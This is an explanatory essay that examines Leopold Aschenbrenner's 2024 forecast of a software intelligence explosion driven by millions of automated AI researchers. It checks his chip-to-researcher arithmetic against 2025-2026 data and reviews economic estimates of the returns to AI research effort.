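# A software intelligence explosion from millions of automated AI researchers

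## The 2024 forecast and the ideas behind it

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes the systems more capable, and the cycle speeds up while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s. Its best-known recent statement is *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner argued that once AI could do the job of a researcher at a leading AI company, the company would run about 100 million copies of it, which would make a decade of software progress in a year or less.

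Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to keep AI systems much smarter than people faithful to human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says it was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He then launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essay, so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast.

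### The claim

The argument is in the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. It starts from human-level AI, by which Aschenbrenner means a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The system need not be able to drive a van or run a biology laboratory. AI researchers work entirely on computers, and he describes their job as a loop of reading the literature, thinking of an idea, coding an experiment and interpreting the result. Some of the field's largest advances were also very simple. One of his examples, the residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output.

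A company that has one automated AI researcher can run many copies of it, because copying software costs nothing and the chips that answer customers' questions can run researchers instead. Aschenbrenner estimates that the copies would equal about 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading lab in 2024. He expects them to work at ten to a hundred times human speed soon afterward.

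The copies would all work on better algorithms. He estimates that human researchers, at the pace of recent years, would make AI software about 100,000 times more efficient in a decade, and that the copies could do the same in a year or less. He assumes that roughly a million times more research effort would speed up research only tenfold, and considers that "conservative if anything".

The last step is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any human. Aschenbrenner likened OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He compared the jump to superintelligence to the jump between those two models, but starting from AI at the level of an expert researcher. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, and thought superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage.

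### Counting progress in factors of ten

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of 100, and five are a factor of 100,000. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, which makes it easy to combine different sources of progress.

Effective compute grows in two main ways. A lab can train a model on more computing power, by buying more or better chips, or it can find algorithms and data that reach the same ability with less computing, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The two gains multiply. If a lab uses ten times as many chips and also discovers a method that needs only a tenth of the computing, its effective compute grows a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs), only one of which comes from the additional chips.

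In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner puts both trends at about 0.5 OOM a year, a little more than a tripling. For algorithms, he relies on two measurements. In image recognition, the computing needed to reach a fixed score fell at about that rate between 2012 and 2021, and the research group Epoch AI found a similar trend for language models from 2012 to 2023. At half an OOM a year, five OOMs take ten years, which explains the phrase "a decade of progress." He separately counts a third kind of gain, "unhobbling," which means fixes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step before it answers.

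He compares the forecast progress to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but by his own estimates, algorithms supplied only one or two of the 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute behind that jump. Larger training runs supplied the rest. In the forecast, algorithms have to supply all five orders of magnitude.

Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.5 OOMs a year is now dated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when training after the initial phase is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the scale of the models and how much of the training process the estimates cover. Part of the gap arises because Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of his 0.5 and thought it would add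 roughly as much again. But he used "a decade of algorithmic progress" and "5+ OOMs" interchangeably, and at tenfold a year five OOMs would take only five years of ordinary progress, while a decade's worth would be ten OOMs, a far more demanding forecast.

Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the progress researchers have credited to algorithms, and that some of the best algorithms help more at larger scale. In one comparison it cites, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design in a small training run and 26 times more efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of past progress was like that, some of the apparent software trend came from growing training runs, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips could not count on the trend continuing. Epoch AI calls this evidence suggestive but shaky,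 and it rests heavily on one set of small experiments.

### What the chips are for, and what an elasticity is

AI companies use their chips to train the models they release, to run finished models (inference), and to test research ideas, usually by training many smaller models (experiment compute). People outside the industry tend to overlook the third use, which is very large. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, generating synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Running models for users cost another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

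In the forecast, inference chips make it possible to run 100 million copies of an automated researcher. But those researchers also need compute for experiments to test their ideas, and copying the researchers does not create more of it.

How much that matters depends on elasticities, an economic concept used in nearly every serious analysis of the forecast. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a gardener uses 10% more fertiliser and harvests 3% more tomatoes, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is about 0.3. If it stays at that level, doubling the fertiliser raises the harvest by only 23%. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Fertiliser is a poor replacement for water, so a gardener with a fixed water supply soon gets almost nothing from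 adding more fertiliser. Much of the dispute over automated research is about whether thinking is an equally poor replacement for experiments, or whether enough careful thought can replace a good many of them.

### From Good's machine to Davidson's model

Alan Turing expressed an early form of the idea in 1951, when he said he expected that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, gave the classic version in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and there would then "unquestionably"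 be an intelligence explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine's ability to design a better one doesn't establish how much better the new machine will be, or how much harder it will be to improve further. If each generation brings half the gain of the one before, improvement continues forever but capability approaches a limit.

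Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", took up that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and framed the answer with a quantity from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

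Yudkowsky sketched three cases. With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", because good ideas run out so quickly that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. With *k* just above 1, AI adds to economic growth gradually, as earlier technologies did. With *k* well above 1, an AI improves itself explosively by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware. Yudkowsky argued for taking the explosive case seriously, partly because human evolution had not needed exponentially more selection to produce large gains in thinking ability. He also described the size of the returns as an open problem that nobody had yet formalised.

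Tom Davidson brought the question into economics with a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The report treated effective compute as the product of software quality, computing per dollar and dollars spent, and simulated how each would grow as AI took over more of the research behind it. It mainly estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them (AGI), with a median of about three years. The report considered the step from AGI to superintelligence only as a side question. Davidson's best guess was that it would take less than a year, because AGI would raise software research effort more than tenfold and software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year. A shorter account, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, added the condition that humanity does not choose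 to go slower.

The main claim of the 2024 forecast was not new. Davidson had credited the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanked Aschenbrenner for feedback, and Aschenbrenner in turn cited Davidson and Shulman as having reached similar conclusions. Aschenbrenner changed the starting assumption and the presentation. Good began with a machine that outdoes every human at everything, and Yudkowsky with a mind that can rebuild itself. Aschenbrenner assumes only many copies of a system about as good as the people who already do the work, with "no sci-fi required". He illustrates this with 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher behind several of the company's most important advances. In his scenario, the copies make the discoveries that human researchers would have made anyway by the mid-2030s, but sooner.

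This makes the forecast much easier to check, since one can count the chips, measure the trend and look at how much extra researchers have helped in the past. But the forecast relies on a stronger assumption to deal with the hardest obstacle, the shortage of compute for experiments. Although the automated researchers start out at about human level, Aschenbrenner assumes here that they have better research intuition than any human, because they have read every paper and learned from every past experiment at the lab.

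### Software alone, or chips as well

Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison has a second lesson, about delay. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small fraction of neutrons arrive late. Without that delay, a pile with the same *k* would have doubled every tenth of a second.

AI development also has fast and slow feedback loops. A lab can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns, perhaps within days. A better chip design has to go through a factory first, and a new factory takes years to build. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill use this difference to distinguish three scenarios. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only the software. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips. In a full-stack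 explosion, AI takes over chip production too, so chips become more numerous as well as better.

Aschenbrenner's year of compressed progress is of the first type. He expects much larger computing clusters by then, and robot factories and an industrial boom after superintelligence, but the five OOMs come from algorithms. This is why the progress he forecasts is so fast and could happen inside a single company. It also leaves the forecast open to objections that apply less to the other two types, because a lab that cannot add chips can only make progress through the experiments it can already run and whatever inefficiency remains in its software.

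Aschenbrenner names five possible bottlenecks himself:

- The automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than human researchers have.
- AI might do most of a researcher's job but not all of it, leaving people to hold up the rest.
- Another five OOMs of algorithmic efficiency might be fundamentally impossible.
- Ideas might become so much harder to find that 100 million researchers merely keep progress at its present pace.
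- Progress might jump at first and then fizzle out as returns to research diminish.

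## How a fleet of chips becomes 100 million researchers

The figure of 100 million comes from a footnote to Situational Awareness, in which Aschenbrenner converts a number of chips into dollars, the dollars into an amount of text, and the text into an equivalent number of people. He offered the calculation as a "simple plausibility demonstration" and thought the exact numbers mattered little. Data from 2025 and 2026 are now relevant to most steps in the calculation.

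### The footnote, line by line

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word comes to about 1.3 tokens. The calculation goes like this:

- By 2027 a leading lab has tens of millions of chips, counted in A100-equivalents (the A100 is a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020). His total works out if the number is 30 million.
- An A100 rents for about $1 an hour, so an hour of the whole fleet costs $30 million.
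- OpenAI charged about $0.03 per thousand tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. A dollar therefore bought 33,000 tokens, and $30 million buys about a trillion.
- A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. This is his rough guess at the pace of an internal monologue.
- A trillion divided by 6,000 is 167 million people thinking without a break, which he rounds to 200 million.
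- The lab keeps half its chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

The estimate is 83 million before rounding to 100 million. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so 100 million automated researchers running around the clock work as many hours as about 420 million employees.

Aschenbrenner estimates how much text a chip can produce by dividing the chip's hourly price by the price per token. He gets 33,000 tokens an hour for one A100, or about nine a second, which he equates to the thinking of five or six people. Token prices also include the seller's profit, so this method underestimates the tokens per chip unless OpenAI was selling at a loss.

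The choice of GPT-4 Turbo's price needs more defence, because a model that could replace a researcher would presumably be larger and cost more to run. Aschenbrenner points out that in 2024 OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 than it had charged for GPT-3 at release. He also cites the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. They imply that the cost of running a model grows only with the square root of its training compute. If effective compute rises by four OOMs, two from chips and two from algorithms, the new model costs two OOMs more to run. If the algorithmic gains cut the cost of running the model as much as the cost of training it, they cancel that increase. He concedes that gains in training do not always carry over to running the model.

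### Trading copies for speed

Much research is sequential, since a researcher often has to see one result before choosing the next experiment. A smaller number of very fast researchers may therefore be worth more than a huge number of ordinary ones. A lab's chips normally serve many copies of a model together. If the lab instead spreads the model over more chips and serves fewer copies, each copy runs faster, but the chips do less work in total. Engineers now routinely measure this tradeoff. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that compares a system's total output with the speed each AI agent gets.

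Aschenbrenner takes his tradeoff between copies and speed from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who estimated that a lab can replace k³ parallel copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, a lab replaces 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. The fast copy does as much work as 25 of the original copies, so the lab loses four-fifths of its total output.

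He supposes that copies start at about five times human speed, roughly GPT-4's pace at release, and concludes that the lab could run 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. The conclusion follows if the lab starts with 100 million copies, each five times as fast as a person. But the footnote got 100 million by dividing the fleet's output by one person's output, so the figure is the number of people whose output the fleet matches. At five times human speed, 20 million copies produce as much as 100 million people.

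| What "100 million" counts | Copies before the trade | Copies after the trade (k = 5) | Total thinking after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, each at 5 times human speed | 100 million | 800,000 at 125 times human speed | 100 million people's worth |
| People's worth of thinking | 20 million | 160,000 at 125 times human speed | 20 million people's worth |

The slip is easy to miss because a million copies at 100 times human speed do equal 100 million people's worth of thinking. But 100 million was the total before the trade, and the trade should have cut it by a factor of five.

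The fivefold gap makes little difference to the overall forecast. Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more effort speeds up progress tenfold. If speed rises as a constant power of effort, that power is one-sixth, and a fifth of the effort would still speed up progress about 7.6 times. The decade of progress would then take 16 months instead of 12. The gap would matter more if extra effort increased speed by more than he assumes.

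Running fewer copies faster on the same chips can't give all 100 million researchers the hundredfold speed that he expects soon after automation begins. The automated researchers would first have to find algorithms that run 10 or 100 times faster. As a precedent, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster, and did about as well on reasoning tests. The precedent is reasonable, but the equivalent of 10 billion people thinking would be a result of the intelligence explosion, not its starting point.

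### Chips and prices since 2024

Analysts now usually count chips in H100-equivalents, named after the A100's successor. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines the unit by a chip's peak rate of low-precision operations. By that measure an H100 equals about three A100s, so the footnote's calculation requires roughly 10 million H100-equivalents.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the fleet looks about right for the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic probably had more than a million. OpenAI internally forecasts data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, compared with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would have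 about 11 million H100-equivalents at 2025 chip efficiency, and chips are becoming more efficient. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Newer chips have also improved faster at running agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) than their raw speed would suggest. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a large model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, adds memory and the links between chips to the usual count of operations. In one benchmark reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates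 Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, kept 57.5 agents running at once, compared with 1.4 for an H200 from the previous generation.

Prices have moved in the same direction. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to the summary of their September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. This doesn't directly test Aschenbrenner's assumption of a flat price for the *best* model's tokens, because the 13-fold fall is for a fixed level of ability. But if the trend held, a lab that had just built an automated researcher could run about 13 times as many copies a year later for the same money. Some of the fall presumably comes from better chips, which a lab with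 a fixed stock wouldn't have.

### How many tokens make an hour of work

The assumption that has held up worst is that an hour of human thought equals 6,000 tokens. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), writing for Epoch AI, tested a version of it in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for running finished models. Chips reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed on this work, so they calculated that the fleet could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day implied around 20 trillion, and their median estimate was 19 trillion.

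That is 0.8 trillion tokens an hour, close to what Aschenbrenner expected in 2027, from about a twentieth of the chips. By his measure, OpenAI was already running the equivalent of 130 million people thinking around the clock in the autumn of 2025. These were clearly not equivalent to 130 million researchers, because GPT-5 could not do a researcher's whole job, and his measure gives too high a count even for the tasks GPT-5 could do.

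Denain and colleagues compared several other ways to estimate how many people the same fleet equals. One uses an estimate that people think at 380 words a minute. Another uses METR's tests of which software tasks AI can complete and how long skilled people need for them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which is 17 to 170 times Aschenbrenner's 6,000. A third method ignores tokens and divides the fleet's computing power by a rough guess at the human brain's.

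| Yardstick | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Workers on OpenAI's 2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monologue, 100 tokens a minute (Situational Awareness) | 48,000 | 400 million (130 million if they never stop) |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on hour-long tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing of a human brain | none | 100,000 |

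Denain and colleagues used the two middle rows to estimate a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They stressed that the figure covers only tasks AI could already do.

Their median of 7 million eight-hour workers for OpenAI's 2025 fleet is closer to Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast than it first appears. After setting half his fleet aside, he has 15 million A100-equivalents left for researchers, about ten times what OpenAI had for running models in 2025. That scales the median to 70 million eight-hour workers, or a little over 20 million working around the clock. He greatly underestimated both the tokens each chip would produce and the tokens an hour of work would require, and the two errors largely offset each other. However, the interval is so wide that 100 million is hardly a better guess than 5 million.

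Later estimates vary just as widely. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted sessions, meaning continuously running copies of a model, which avoids the conversion into human thought. They projected how many chips manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, since that memory is the scarce component, and multiplied by the number of sessions each chip can sustain. They estimated that these chips could run 33 to 171 million sessions of today's best models, which would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

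Those are all the world's new chips, with none set aside for training or experiments. A lab that had a fifth of them and kept half for research would run 3 to 17 million sessions of a top model. These sessions could work much faster than people, but Li and Bye note that the quality of the work varies.

Forecasters who expect very fast progress often give fewer copies and higher speeds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed, in a passage that opens the essay *Counting AGIs*. The *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In the forecast, a leading company runs about 1 million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027 on only 6% of its computing, mostly on chips specialised for running models. Each copy thinks at 500 words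 a second, which the forecast treats as 50 times human speed. That implies a person thinks at 600 words a minute, about eight times the pace Aschenbrenner assumes. At his pace, the same million copies would amount to 400 million people. Much of the difference between the two forecasts comes from how fast they assume a person thinks.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of research

Some tokens take much less computation than others, and a plain count doesn't reflect this. An agent works in many small steps, and the model rereads the whole session at each one. Chips cache the results of earlier steps, so most of this rereading takes little computation. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) collected agentic coding sessions for a benchmark in *AgentX*, and more than 95% of the input came from the cache. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that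 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens, mostly for rereading, while people used 1.4 trillion. Quartz (2026) describes a Stanford study that found agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or ordinary reasoning about code. A token count can therefore overstate how much thinking agents do, for example when an agent reads a long file 50 times.

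The value of a token also depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, as Denain and colleagues point out, and it might use a million tokens on a bug that an engineer finds in an hour. On some tasks no number of tokens is enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A lab gets 100 million researchers from its chips only if the model can do the whole job. Otherwise, more tokens produce more of the work the model can already do.

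### What copying adds

A token count also understates the copies' advantages in some ways. Each human researcher needs decades of education and then months to learn how a particular lab works, whereas a lab trains a model once. Aschenbrenner notes that bringing 100 million new employees up to speed would be very hard, but a lab can teach one automated researcher and then copy it. The copies also don't tire or compete for promotion. If a million copies start with the same long briefing, the chips can process it once, cache the result and reuse it.

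He goes further and expects copies to share context directly, perhaps by reading one another's internal states, and to learn in parallel from what every other copy does, quickly building up the equivalent of millennia of experience. Denain and colleagues also think copies could build up knowledge much faster than people if they can learn on the job and pass on what they learn. But a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it works. A copy that discovers something useful can write it down, but the others then have to read it and hold it in memory. The lab can also train the next version on records of the work, which takes computing away from other uses.

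Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a hundred copies are more likely to make the same mistake than a hundred people with different training. Those people may disagree about which experiment to run, and one of them may be right. A lab can vary the copies by giving them different instructions and material to read. Counting chips can't show how many copies could do useful work at the same time.

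## Converting more researchers into faster progress

Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes that a million times more research effort would speed up research tenfold. In economists' standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, two parameters determine whether that assumption is modest and whether the speed-up would last.

### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Other researchers have since applied it to computer chips, farming, medicine and AI software. For software, with A as its efficiency and S as research effort, the equation is:

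growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A doubles when the same task needs half as much computing. S is usually the number of researchers, or research spending adjusted for wages. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

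The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of constant size makes progress at half its old pace once software has become four times as efficient. To keep progress steady, the lab has to keep adding researchers.

### What a decade in a year requires

When automation begins, the software has not yet changed, so the immediate speed-up from a given rise in effort depends only on λ. If effort rises by some factor, the pace of progress rises by that factor to the power λ. A million is ten to the sixth power, so a million-fold rise in effort brings a tenfold speed-up if λ is only 1/6. A hundredfold rise needs a λ of 1/2 for the same speed-up.

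| Rise in research effort | λ needed for a tenfold speed-up | Speed-up if λ is 0.4 | Speed-up if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000-fold | 1/6 | 250-fold | 16,000-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 1/4 | 40-fold | 630-fold |
| 100-fold | 1/2 | 6-fold | 25-fold |
| 10-fold | 1 | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |

The values in the last two columns come from earlier models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 to calculate its default β for software. An online post, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, takes its value of 0.7 from Davidson's 2023 model. Both values are modelling assumptions, not observations of a lab whose workforce grew a million-fold.

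Aschenbrenner's 1/6 is far below both, which is why he calls his assumption conservative. It has to be low because his tenfold figure also allows for the shortage of computing for experiments, which a λ for researchers alone would leave out. λ might also not stay constant over such a large rise in the number of researchers, since only so many can usefully work at once.

The claim is much less certain if effort rises by less than a million-fold, which could happen even with millions of copies. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that the first system able to do a researcher's whole job might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. That is roughly ten times the few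 hundred researchers at a leading lab in 2024, so a tenfold speed-up would need a λ of 1. Eth and Davidson expect the thinking time needed to fall soon afterward, so the slow start would delay the speed-up more than prevent it. Labs have also grown, which makes any given number of copies a smaller multiple of the human workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading labs rose two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

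### When better software adds researchers

To deliver a decade of progress in a year, the speed-up also has to last while software becomes 100,000 times more efficient. As ideas get harder to find, the copies slow down. But better software also lets the lab run more copies. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so S grows in step with A. Replacing S with c × A, where c stands for the fixed stock of chips, gives:

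growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so each improvement speeds up the next. In the equation, A then becomes infinite in finite time. In reality, progress would accelerate until something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, slowed it. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement comes more slowly than the last. If they are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate.

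The comparison depends on one ratio, r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. When effort grows at a steady rate, r is also how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past data without knowing λ and β separately.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, which lets the lab run two researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), r is about 0.6. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5), r is about 1.7. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the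 whole infinite series would fit into eight months.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, after which progress slows much further. If r is 3 instead, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

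### The essay's estimate and its replies to two objections

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes a rough estimate of r. Software efficiency grew by half an order of magnitude a year, or 100-fold in four years. He guesses that the number of people doing relevant work at a leading lab rose at most tenfold over the same period, from tens to hundreds. Two orders of magnitude in efficiency for one in effort gives an r of about 2. He treats this as a lower bound because he is unsure that effort rose even tenfold after adjusting for researcher quality.

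He uses the estimate to answer the objection that ideas will get so much harder to find that automated researchers would only sustain the old pace. If a tenfold rise in staff every four years was enough to sustain the trend, a million-fold rise is 24 years' worth of that growth. It would be a coincidence if this were just enough to keep progress steady, and he calls that a "knife-edge" assumption. His reply is strong against the claim that automation would change nothing, but it doesn't establish the size of the speed-up, which depends on λ.

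The other objection is that progress would jump and then fizzle. Aschenbrenner answers that he estimates r to be well above 1, and that even a fizzle could deliver five OOMs. A fizzle would be what economists call a level effect, a one-time gain, rather than a growth effect, which permanently raises the rate of growth. He compares it to a country raising its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP. Growth would be much faster for decades before diminishing returns brought it back to its old rate.

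The equation gives the size of the one-time gain. The table below uses his assumptions of half an OOM a year before automation, a tenfold speed-up on the first day and a λ of 1/6. It also assumes that the number of copies grows in step with efficiency while the chips stay fixed.

| r | Software gain in the first year | Time to a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 100,000-fold | 8 months |
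| 1 | 100,000-fold | 1 year |
| 0.5 | about 600-fold | 3 years |
| 0.32 | about 100-fold | 14 years |

At an r of 0.5, progress would slow from the first day, but a year would still bring almost six years of progress at the old pace. This supports Aschenbrenner's point that a large burst doesn't need a self-sustaining reaction. But fitting the full decade of progress into a year would need an r of about 1, unless the first-day speed-up is larger than he assumes. At an r of 0.32, the copies would take longer to make that progress than the ten years he expects human researchers to need, because the human trend relies on labs adding people and chips every year.

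### Measuring r

The lowest value in the table is for the US economy as a whole. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, estimated r at about 0.32, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Epoch AI repeated the calculation and got 0.25. Bloom and colleagues also studied individual industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, and found that steady progress required ever more research effort.

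That finding means β is above zero, but r can still be above 1, because research effort can grow quickly while the technology improves even faster. Computer hardware is the clearest example. Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though he and Eth think these figures may be somewhat too high.

Most estimates for software come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play and record how many tests they run on proposed changes, which gave Erdil and colleagues a detailed history of both progress and effort. For the other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of authors publishing relevant papers.

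| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | computing needed to play at a given strength | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | efficiency of solving programs | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | computing needed for training | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | data needed for training | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
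| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | efficiency of solving programs | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Only the SAT solver range lies entirely above 1, and SAT solvers have little in common with language models. The chess estimate is just over one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. Epoch AI gave the chess estimate the most weight because it had the best data, and concluded that the evidence for a software-only explosion was not strong.

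Some of these figures also don't measure what the feedback loop depends on, which is how much compute a lab needs to run each automated researcher. The vision estimate concerns training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns data. More efficient training can help indirectly by letting a lab train a more capable model with the same chips, but measuring that benefit requires estimating how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

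Deciding what counts as research effort is harder still. A count of people working on leading chess programs may grow much faster than a count of everyone working on game-playing software, because it starts from a smaller base. The faster the measured effort grows, the lower the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort they tried fitted the data significantly better than assuming effort had no effect. We can therefore learn little from the data about the returns to research, but this doesn't mean that research is useless.

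### From 1.4 to a range of 0.5 to 2

Eth and Davidson start from the vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it for AI as a whole. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. The estimate also leaves out gains that combine with better training algorithms, such as improved fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model. They think these could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. Their very rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds is an r of 4, because the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year.

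Their best guess from this evidence is that r is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would have fixed hardware. This difference matters partly because researchers with ever larger computers could keep finding easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before.

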